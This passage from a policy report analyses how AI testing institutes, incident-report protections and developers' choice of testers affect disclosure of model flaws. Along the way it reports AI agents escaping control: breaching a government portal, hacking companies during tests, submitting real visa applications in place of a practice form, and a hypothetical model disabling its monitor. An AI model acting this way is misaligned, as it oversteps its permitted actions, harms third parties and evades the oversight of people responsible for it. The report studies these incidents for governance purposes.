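| A closed model, with frequent bans | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| A closed model, with a safe harbour | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Open weights | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

With these numbers, a safe harbour nearly doubles how much a tester can publish about a closed model without losing early access to the next one.

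The result also depends on when a finding does the most damage. If a flaw found after release does the developer twice as much damage, because customers have already built products on the model, d counts double and the limit in the third row rises from 0.40 to 0.70. The developer would then have a strong reason to give the institute early access. If the press has lost interest by the time the flaw is found and the damage is half as great, the limit falls from 0.40 to 0.25.

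All this assumes the developer expects the institute to test its products uninvited. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek raise d for OpenAI or Anthropic only if those companies believe CAISI would treat them the same way.

A higher d also does little to prevent harm that occurs before release. No outsider with a subscription could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it began in OpenAI's own test. Testing takes time even after release, and CAISI published its report on Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model came out. A company that serves its own model can still fix a flaw at that point, but no company can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

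If a company sells access to a model before releasing its weights, institutes can test the model while the weights can still be withheld. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards because it judged the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A two-week delay leaves time for little more than automated tests, though. Institutes also can't count on Chinese companies continuing to release weights, because Beijing is reportedly considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

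## Legal protection for information companies share with government

Testing a released model reveals little about failures inside the developer's own systems. If an agent escapes during training, an institute usually hears of it only if the developer decides to report it, and in 2026 some developers were slow to do so. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

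OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared early findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. It did not blame the law for the delay. But a company does take legal risks when it tells a government about a flaw, and removing those risks may lead to earlier and fuller reports.

### What a developer risks by telling

Suppose a developer finds that a model in training has learned to switch off its monitor, and its engineers want help from CAISSI. A memo they send the centre becomes a federal record, which anyone may request under the Freedom of Information Act. A customer who later suffers a loss can demand the memo in a lawsuit and use it to show that the company knew about the problem. Shareholders can do the same, which matters to a company about to go public. A competitor might learn how the developer trains its models, and a leak might show criminals how to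 repeat the failure.

The memo could also reach people whose job is to bring cases against the company. In October 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to organise its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that this group is also the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, the White House body that wants developers to report incidents. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson helps lead that body. His commission had taken steps toward legal action against AI companies over product safety, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an account of a Bloomberg report in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News.

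### What the law can promise

An exemption from freedom-of-information law lets an agency refuse public requests for the information it covers. American law already exempts confidential commercial information. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold a nuclear-industry body's safety reports because the body had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. But under a general exemption an agency may have to defend each refusal in court, so companies prefer a statute that names their information as exempt.

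A bar on use goes further by stopping regulators, and sometimes private plaintiffs, from using a report against the company that made it. They can normally still use the same facts if they get them from another source, and most such laws make exceptions for crimes.

Legal privilege needs separate protection. A company's lawyers often run the investigation after a serious incident so that the findings stay confidential. Most American courts hold that a company gives up this privilege against everyone if it shows the findings to a government agency. A statute can provide that sharing the findings with an agency does not waive the privilege.

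Developers also need to warn one another about weaknesses their models share. Competitors who exchange technical details risk being accused of collusion. An antitrust exemption removes that risk while leaving price-fixing illegal.

Finally, a government can send the reports to a body that has no power to punish. CAISI and AISI already lack that power, but the protection is weak if they are allowed to pass what they learn to a regulator.

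### Two American laws on shared information

Congress passed the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 after the attacks of September 2001, when the government wanted to know about weak points in privately owned power grids, pipelines and networks. If a company voluntarily sends such information to the Department of Homeland Security and marks it as protected, the information is exempt from federal and state disclosure laws, and sharing it does not waive privilege. If the company submitted the information in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil case without the company's written consent. Officials may still use it in criminal investigations and give it to Congress. The Act doesn't protect information that the government or anyone else obtains independently.

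Companies were slow to use it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2006 that the department had received about 290 submissions in roughly two years. Companies were unsure what the government needed, how it would use the information and who would see it.

The Act would also be a poor model for a testing institute. A federal employee who knowingly discloses protected information without authority can go to prison for up to a year. The government may warn the public about a threat, but it must conceal the source and any proprietary details. An institute under the same rule could announce that some AI models share a weakness, but it could hardly name them.

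The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers a narrower kind of information, mainly signs of a cyberattack and the means of stopping one. The Act exempts this information from disclosure laws, preserves legal privilege and lets competitors exchange it. Agencies may not use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities, but they may use it to inform new cybersecurity rules and to investigate or prosecute some serious crimes.

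The Act's best-known promise, protection from liability, only stops people from suing a company for sharing information under the Act's rules. A customer harmed by a flaw the company reports can still sue over it. The company must also remove personal details unrelated to the threat, and it normally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's channels to be protected from lawsuits. A memo sent straight to CAISI, in the Commerce Department, would not qualify.

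The Act was still in force at the start of December 2026. It first expired at the end of September 2025, and Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two lapses since then. Congress has kept reviving it through short-term funding laws, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the latest lasts until 11 December. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035 and add a definition of AI, but the Senate had not begun to debate its own version by early November. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) names Senator Rand Paul as the main obstacle. He wants any long renewal to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

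The uncertainty over renewal is a rough test of whether the protection matters. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal of the protection. He thought the doubt might have put off new participants. His members already had systems and habits for sharing, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of how the protection affects a company deciding whether to start.

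Legal protection has not been enough to keep sharing high. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, although the Act was in force throughout. Part of the fall came from one federal agency that stopped contributing because of security concerns. The programme also had no plan for recruiting and keeping contributors. Before the Act passed, the department had conceded that settling the legal questions would not automatically lead companies to share information (Serbu, 2015).

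### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, responded by inviting pilots and controllers to report their mistakes. Few people want to admit mistakes to the agency that can take away their licence, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began to receive the reports instead. Its staff read each report, call the reporter if something is unclear, and remove identifying details before adding the report to a database that the public can search.

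FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports in enforcement, except those about accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had not committed another proven violation in the previous five years.

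NASA has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year, and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. These numbers show that people will use a scheme they trust. Because people choose whether to report, the numbers don't measure how often mistakes happen. They also don't measure how many people would have reported without the waiver.

Denmark provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected the reporters from punishment, except in cases such as sabotage and gross negligence. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control company, wrote that Naviair received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The same law made it an offence not to report, so the increase can't be attributed to protection alone. The most useful lesson for AI may be that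 a law can require people to report and also promise not to punish those who do.

Pilots differ from AI developers in two ways. A pilot who reports an error risks losing her licence, but she gains little by hiding a danger that could kill her too, whereas a developer may profit from a product whose risks fall on other people. Removing a pilot's name from one of 100,000 reports hides her identity well, but leading AI developers are so few that anyone in the industry could often identify the company from a report describing the model, the date and the test.

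### Rules for AI in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but the Act does not stop them from using a report against the company that submitted it. The AI Office can also investigate developers, and the Commission can fine them.

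OpenAI reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. They add that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack, because the Act's definition of a serious incident centres on deaths, damage to critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. A developer in the same position may read the definition narrowly and not report the incident, or it might equally decide to send a fuller report, which is what the AI Office wants.

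California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office may share them with other parts of government, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymised annual summary. Like the EU's Act, SB 53 has no general bar on using a report in enforcement. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, with essentially the same definition of an incident. Fischer and Presta find that no escape by an AI agent has so far clearly met that definition.

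The California report by Bommasani and colleagues recommended incident reporting partly so that existing regulators could act on the risks it uncovered. NASA's scheme takes the opposite approach. Both can make sense, because a regulator needs evidence to act on, while a body trying to learn about near misses needs people to volunteer information that no rule requires them to reveal.

### British exemptions

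Britain's Freedom of Information Act applies to AISI because it is part of a government department. The department can refuse to release information that a developer gave it in confidence if release would be an actionable breach of that confidence. It can also withhold information to protect commercial interests or national security, but in those cases it must weigh the public interest in disclosure. The requester can appeal a refusal to the Information Commissioner and then to a tribunal.

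The exemption for confidences covers information that the department obtained from someone else, so it fits a developer's internal documents well but AISI's own test results less well. To keep those results secret, the department might have to rely on grounds that the public interest can override. None of these exemptions stops ministers or regulators from using what AISI learns. They also don't stop AISI from publishing it, although a confidentiality agreement might.

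The table compares the protection that each system gives to a report.

| System | Who receives the report | Public access | Use against whoever reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Act of 2002 | Department of Homeland Security | None, apart from general warnings | Barred in civil cases without consent; allowed in criminal ones |
| US Act of 2015 | Mainly the Department of Homeland Security | None on request | Barred for regulating lawful activity; allowed for some crimes |
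| NASA's aviation scheme | NASA | Reports without identifying details | Barred, except for accidents and crimes |
| EU AI Act | AI Office | Trade secrets protected | Allowed |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual summary | Allowed |
| UK freedom-of-information law | AISI's department | Depends on the exemption | Allowed |

### The statement of October 2026

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had filed 20 visa applications on the department's website during testing. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted that. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

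The Super Intelligence Force responded the next day that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement. The force's leaders also warned that late notification "will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

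The statement does not appear to be legally binding. The task force is a group of officials who advise the president, and a legal duty to report would need a statute or a rule authorised by one. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October. On 17 October its chair, Jay Clayton, still described mandatory reporting as something it was considering, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Six weeks later, Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly required companies to report an AI agent's escape. Developers may comply anyway, since the same administration ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreign users.

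On 16 October NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that they define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. In an ordinary cyber incident a computer system is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble, so a report about a control incident may fall outside protections written for cyberattacks.

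### From threats to incentives

By November the task force had begun to discuss liability relief, but three accounts of its 12 November meeting differ on who would get it. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes relief for owners of critical infrastructure, who could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. Shorouk News reports that officials urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months, perhaps longer, so that AI companies would report serious incidents.

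Relief from liability for a hospital that an AI agent has attacked protects a victim that could have done little to make the agent safer, while relief for the agent's developer protects the company best placed to prevent the attack. If the developer's relief covers private lawsuits as well as government penalties, the hospital could also be left to pay for the damage.

Congress has several narrower proposals. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) would let developers exchange information about severe AI risks without breaking antitrust law. They could also agree to delay a dangerous model if they first notified the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission in writing. A developer that relied on the exemption would have to prove it acted in good faith, and it could not exchange prices or divide up a market. The government would have to keep the notices secret, so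 the public might never learn why two companies had held back a model. The amendment covers exchanges between companies and would not protect a report to CAISSI.

The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. The board would have no regulatory power, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

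A government clearinghouse called Gold Eagle already collects reports from developers and infrastructure operators about software flaws that AI models discover. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, advises participants to check whether the 2015 Act covers them and, if the Act lapses, to look for protection in Gold Eagle's contract terms. Daniel thinks the Act's definitions could already cover much of what AI companies need to share, but would add new threats to them, such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by querying it. The Act would probably also need new wording to cover a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon, since that doesn't threaten the security of any computer system.

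### Secrets the public needs

Critics of protection fear that a company will report a flaw in order to bury it. In March 2007, for example, before the scandal over its fatigue cracks became public, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed compulsory crack inspections on 46 aircraft. Under a voluntary disclosure programme, separate from NASA's, an airline could avoid a penalty by reporting a violation and stopping it at once. The FAA's official accepted the report, but Southwest flew the same aircraft on another 1,451 flights, without passengers' knowledge, before inspecting them.

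The programme's rules were sound in this case because they required the airline to stop, but nobody outside the relationship could check that it had stopped. A law for AI could withhold protection until an institute confirmed the repair, and a second official body could audit those confirmations.

Better still, a law can let the public read a finding while limiting its use in lawsuits. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, publishes its conclusions about their causes. Nobody may use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but plaintiffs can use its investigators' factual records and gather their own evidence. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would still suffer bad publicity, and people it had harmed could still sue, but they could not use the government's conclusions as evidence.

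A 2022 American law on cyber incidents also keeps a company's report, and drafts prepared solely for it, out of court, but plaintiffs can still seek ordinary logs and emails. If a company covered by the law fails to report and the government has to use a subpoena, officials may pass what they obtain to prosecutors or regulators, so companies are better protected if they report before that happens.

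A law could also limit secrecy by setting a publication deadline, such as 90 days, which the institute could extend only by explaining in writing why the danger remained. This differs from letting the whole protective law expire, as Congress has done with the 2015 Act. Developers would know in advance when particular information would become public, and reports they had already made would keep their protection from misuse.

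All these designs depend on the developer noticing the incident. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the attack on Hugging Face, other companies found similar incidents they had missed or not disclosed. The paper calls for reporting that doesn't depend on developers, partly because anyone can now run capable open models with no company watching. A confidential channel for developers can't replace reports from victims and outside researchers.

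### Protection and deterrence

In the earlier model of a developer's choice, L is what the developer loses when a tester publishes an adverse finding. Suppose 60 of L's 100 units come from customers and the press, and 40 from lawsuits and regulators. A law that keeps the report, but not the underlying facts, out of court might halve the legal part, while full immunity would remove it. The other values in the table come from the starting case, except that developers in the last row become less careful because they lose less from flaws.

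| Protection | Chance of a flaw (p) | L | Highest disclosure rate (c*) | Flawed models in 100 | Flaws never published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 100 | 0.10 | 20 | 18 |
| Report protected, facts open | 0.2 | 80 | 0.125 | 20 | 17.5 |
| Full immunity | 0.2 | 60 | 0.17 | 20 | 16.7 |
| Full immunity, less careful developers | 0.3 | 60 | 0.11 | 30 | 26.7 |

Protection lets the tester publish more without losing access, but a modest fall in care outweighs that gain. In the last row, the public remains unaware of nearly nine more flaws than it would without protection.

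Immunity may still be worthwhile if it persuades a reluctant developer to cooperate, because the developer can then privately repair the flaws the tester finds. Suppose the tester finds 80% of serious flaws and the developer repairs every one it hears about. A careless developer that cooperates then has 6 flawed models in 100, while a careful one that refuses to cooperate has 20. But a careful developer that would have cooperated without immunity would have had only 4, so granting it immunity makes matters worse.

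Nobody seems to have measured how much of developers' care comes from fear of the law. The legal part of L may be small now, because the main American law against hacking requires intent, and Fischer and Presta conclude that companies are mostly not responsible when their agents break out. If lawsuits and regulators accounted for only 5 of the 100 units, full immunity would raise the highest disclosure rate from 0.10 to about 0.105. A government offer of immunity would then give developers little reason to change their behaviour until the law made them liable for what their agents do.

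## Several government testers and developers' choice between them

A developer that dislikes one institute's terms or last report may be able to take its next model to another. Tester shopping means choosing the tester that the developer expects to be most lenient. If developers can do this, having several institutes weakens testing. But a second tester can also catch a flaw that the first missed or kept private.

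### How the institutes are related

Britain's AISI and the American centre, now called CAISSI, have worked together most closely. They published joint tests of American models in 2024 and of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. The European Union's AI Office also evaluates models, but it is a regulator with legal powers over developers that operate in Europe.

All three belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The other members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the network was founded in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, that it took its present name around the time of a meeting in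 San Diego, and that Britain became its coordinator.

The network has run at least three joint exercises. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and found that small differences in how they ran a test could noticeably change the score. The second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the AI Office was one of three members that ran the exercise's cybersecurity tests. The United States isn't on the published participant lists for the second or third exercise.

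The members use these exercises to compare methods, not to decide whether a product is safe. The institutes didn't need Meta's permission for the first exercise because Meta had published Llama's weights. The exercises therefore show little about what the members would do if a developer gave one of them access to an unreleased model and refused the others.

Some governments are trying to cooperate more closely. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share information about frontier models and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). In November President Macron of France hosted the signing of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration that commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Six countries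 and ten companies signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Britain took part in the meeting but isn't among the six countries she lists.

### Whether developers choose for leniency

When access is voluntary, a developer can choose its government testers by refusing some of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with both AISI and the American centre, but Google DeepMind worked with AISI for some time before announcing an American agreement.

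A developer can have good reasons to limit how many institutes test its models. Each one takes up engineers' time and is another place from which a secret model might leak. Institutes also differ in expertise, and an American company worried about nuclear secrets will naturally ask American officials.

No public evidence shows that a developer chose one government institute over another because it expected leniency. Anthropic's refusal to give Mythos 5.1 to AISI looks most like such a choice, but an instruction from Washington is a more likely explanation. It would be hard to prove that a company was seeking leniency, because it could almost always cite security or its launch schedule.

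Developers can also spot a lenient institute more easily than anyone else. The public sees only what an institute publishes, but a developer that has worked with two institutes also knows which flaws each one reported to it privately, and can compare those flaws with the published reports.

Developers have much more choice among outside evaluators, whom they sometimes pay. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that evaluators who want repeat business have a reason to produce flattering findings. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, some of which might benefit from the funding system the paper proposes, but the incentive they describe doesn't depend on who points it out.

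Developers may still be able to choose their tester when a law requires testing. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but according to Kalkar and colleagues, the law doesn't specify who decides which auditors qualify. A bill in Ohio would license voluntary verifiers and let each decide which risks to assess. Under such a law, a developer worried about cyberattacks could hire a verifier that examines only bias, and truthfully say that a licensed body had assessed its model.

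### One mild tester or two independent ones

Suppose one tester has a disclosure rate of 0.4 and another a rate of 0.1. A developer that needs only one of them and wants to avoid bad news will choose the second. The effective rate is then 0.1, the same as it would be without the stricter tester.

If two testers with rates of 0.4 both examine the model, the public misses a flaw only when neither publishes it. If their results are independent, the chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, and the combined disclosure rate is

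1 − 0.6² = 0.64

Independence here means that one tester's failure to report a flaw doesn't make the other's failure more likely. In practice it often does. Suppose half of all serious flaws are easy to find with current methods, and each tester reports 80% of those but none of the hard ones. Each still has a reporting rate of 0.4. Together they report 96% of the easy flaws, so their combined rate is only 0.48. If the two always reported exactly the same flaws, the second tester would add nothing.

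The table uses the earlier assumption that one model in five has a serious flaw.

| Arrangement | Combined disclosure rate | Chance of a flaw after clean results |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the milder of two testers (0.4 and 0.1) | 0.10 | 18.4% |
| One tester at 0.4 | 0.40 | 13.0% |
| Two testers at 0.4 that both miss the hard half of flaws | 0.48 | 11.5% |
| Two independent testers at 0.4 | 0.64 | 8.3% |

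### Why two testers may miss the same flaw

Institutes that use the same methods will tend to miss the same problems. AISI publishes Inspect, a free program for running evaluations, and other testers, including METR, use it. An error in a shared program or set of questions could mislead every tester that uses it.

The network is deliberately making its members' methods more alike. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, it presented its first best-practice guidance, which covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out what a model can do. The guidance should help institutes avoid mistakes and understand one another's scores, but it may also reduce the number of tests that only one institute would think to run.

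A paper from the French institute, INESIA, recommends a sensible procedure that could have this effect. Testers with limited resources would start with light tests and look deeper only where those reveal something. If AISI and CAISSI used the same light test to decide where to look, both would miss any flaw it missed, however good their later tests were. Testing whole AI systems instead of just models, the subject of the Singaporean institute's paper, could add variety, because a tester that examines the complete product will miss different things from one that examines only the model.

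Staff at different testers can also share blind spots. Kalkar and colleagues write that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff, and they cite a warning about an intellectual "monoculture". If evaluators trained together, worked for the same companies and worry about the same risks, they may all dismiss the same odd result. The staff exchanges that Britain and Canada are considering would spread knowledge but also make their institutes slightly more alike.

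Secrecy rules affect how many flaws two institutes publish between them. Suppose each independently finds 80% of all flaws, so that together they find 96%, and each may publish half of what it finds. If they choose what to publish independently, together they publish 64% of all flaws. If the developer's contracts forbid both to discuss the same half of all flaws, they publish only 48%.

A shared rule about what to withhold can be reasonable. The Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold biological and cyber test data and the details of jailbreaks, which could help attackers. Institutes could follow that rule and still announce that they had found a serious flaw. A rule against mentioning the flaw at all would remove much of the benefit of a second tester.

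### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on what happens when a company chooses its own examiner took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the environmental regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

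Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. For two years, 240 continued as before. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated some of these auditors' measurements to check their accuracy, and in the second year the auditors could also earn more by being accurate.

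Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, meaning soot and dust in the air. Independent measurements found that 59% did. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, they disclosed only about 12% of violations (7 of every 59). Many of their figures fell suspiciously just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditing firms worked in both groups and were more honest under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories also reduced their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its audits.

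The trial is strong evidence that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors can ruin audits. It is weaker evidence for random assignment, because the researchers also changed the payments and added checks. Auditors assigned at random but never checked might still have made up their figures to save effort.

Gujarat's auditors needed the factories' fees, so they resemble paid outside evaluators more than AISI or CAISI. The factories also had to undergo an audit, whereas a developer that disliked its randomly assigned tester could refuse to be tested. Gujarat also had a legal limit for dust and a regulator that could punish the worst offenders. Without similar penalties for AI developers, more honest testing would leave the public better informed, but developers might make smaller improvements to their models than the factories made to their emissions.

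### How honest raters can produce inflated ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold bundles of mortgages paid rating agencies to grade them. Kalkar and colleagues recount that if one agency refused a top grade, the bank could try another, and that investors relied on grades that understated the risk.

The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) that this can happen even if every agency is honest. In their model, agencies make unbiased estimates that contain some error. The seller sees several estimates and publishes the most favourable, and investors don't allow for the ones the seller left out. The more complicated the asset, the more the agencies disagree, and the more the seller gains by shopping.

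The same thing could happen with two honest AI testers that each find 40% of serious flaws. If the developer sees both results and may publish whichever it likes, the public learns of a flaw only when both testers find it. If the results are independent, that happens for 16% of serious flaws (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 40% for a single tester whose results are always public. Independence therefore helps the public when both results are published, but harms it when the developer chooses which one to publish.

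In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro add agencies that may deliberately inflate grades. Inflating grades earns an agency fees but risks its reputation. It is most profitable when many investors take grades at face value and during booms, when there are more fees to earn and a failure is less likely to expose the agency. Competition can make matters worse by giving sellers more agencies to shop among. The paper recommends making sellers pay before they know the grade and publishing every grade an agency produces.

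In Lizzeri's earlier model, competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, which seems to contradict this. The results differ mainly because Lizzeri's buyers assume the worst about a seller who hides something, while some of the investors in Bolton and colleagues' model don't notice that anything is hidden. AI customers are probably more like those investors, because few of them know which institutes a developer approached, let alone what each institute found.

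Evidence from real markets also suggests that competition can do harm. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as the rating agency Fitch gained market share, its two larger rivals gave companies higher grades, and those grades became worse at predicting default. Fitch didn't expand at random, so other changes in the same industries may explain some of this.

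AISI and CAISI don't give grades, so a developer can't get a better grade by switching between them. But if customers treat all government testing as equal, the developer has no reason to choose the stricter institute.

### European medical-device certifiers

In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies certify medical devices such as hip replacements. The manufacturer chooses one and pays it, and a certificate from any of them lets the manufacturer sell the device throughout the EU.

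The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants under this system. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality controls. PIP secretly filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received its products before French officials inspected the factory in 2010 and stopped sales. TÜV Rheinland had visited eight times, always by appointment, and PIP hid the evidence beforehand. PIP's founder went to prison for fraud. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too, but a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021.

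Nothing in the PIP case shows that the company picked TÜV Rheinland for leniency, though people often cite it as an example of what happens when companies choose their own certifiers. The case is better evidence against announcing visits in advance and relying on a company's paperwork. The closest equivalent risk in AI testing is that a developer may give testers a different version from the one it sells.

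We learn more about shopping for lenient certifiers from an undercover investigation in 2012 by the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph*. Reporters posing as a manufacturer took plans for an imaginary metal hip to several certifiers. The hip had faults like those of a real one that its maker had recalled. Some certifiers were willing to help get it approved, and one assured the reporters that it was on manufacturers' side. So a manufacturer that looked for a lenient certifier could find one, though the reporters couldn't tell how many real manufacturers had looked.

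The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made it harder for manufacturers to shop around for a certifier. Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers, but they may not apply to two at once for the same assessment, and they must declare whether another certifier has refused it or whether they withdrew an earlier application. Certifiers must also tell one another about refusals and withdrawals, and make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years.

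### What might prevent shopping for AI testers

Random assignment would do most to remove the developer's choice. If models went at random to testers with rates of 0.4 and 0.1, the average rate would be 0.25 instead of the 0.1 that shopping produces. Random assignment would also expose the lenient tester. If one model in five had flaws, the strict tester would publish findings on about 8% of its models and the lenient one on 2%. Because both would receive a similar mix of models, the difference would reflect the testers. But leading laboratories release a model only about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so a reliable pattern could take years to appear.

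Kalkar and colleagues propose a scheme for outside evaluators in which developers would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and the fund's administrator would assign evaluators by rotation or competition. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it could not choose a more lenient one. The scheme would need a statute, because a developer could leave a voluntary one as soon as it was assigned a strict evaluator. National institutes are also hard to assign at random, since the British government would hardly let a lottery decide whether it could examine a dangerous model.

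A common minimum set of tests would limit how lenient any tester could be. Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues that findings can't currently be compared because every team has its own benchmarks, access and computing power. If every tester had to run the same core tests and publish the results, and those tests revealed 25% of serious flaws, a developer that chose the most lenient tester would face a detection rate of at least 25%, up from 10%.

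The common set would also make testers' results more alike. A strict tester with a total rate of 0.4 could get 0.25 from the common set and the rest from its own tests. Two such testers would together have a rate of 0.52, compared with 0.64 if fully independent. Developers might also train their models to pass tests they could predict. A small common set, with most testing time left for each institute's own secret tests, would preserve most of the advantage of having two testers. The institutes could agree on a common set without a new law, but making developers submit to it would require one.

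If testers could see one another's results, one institute might be able to publish a flaw that another could not. That may have happened with Kimi K3, because AISI published the joint assessment after the White House had halted the American centre's own reports. But Kimi K3 was a Chinese model, and Washington might have objected to a joint report on an American one. Governments can normally agree to share results if developers' contracts allow it, and would need legislation only if a secrecy law prevented sharing.

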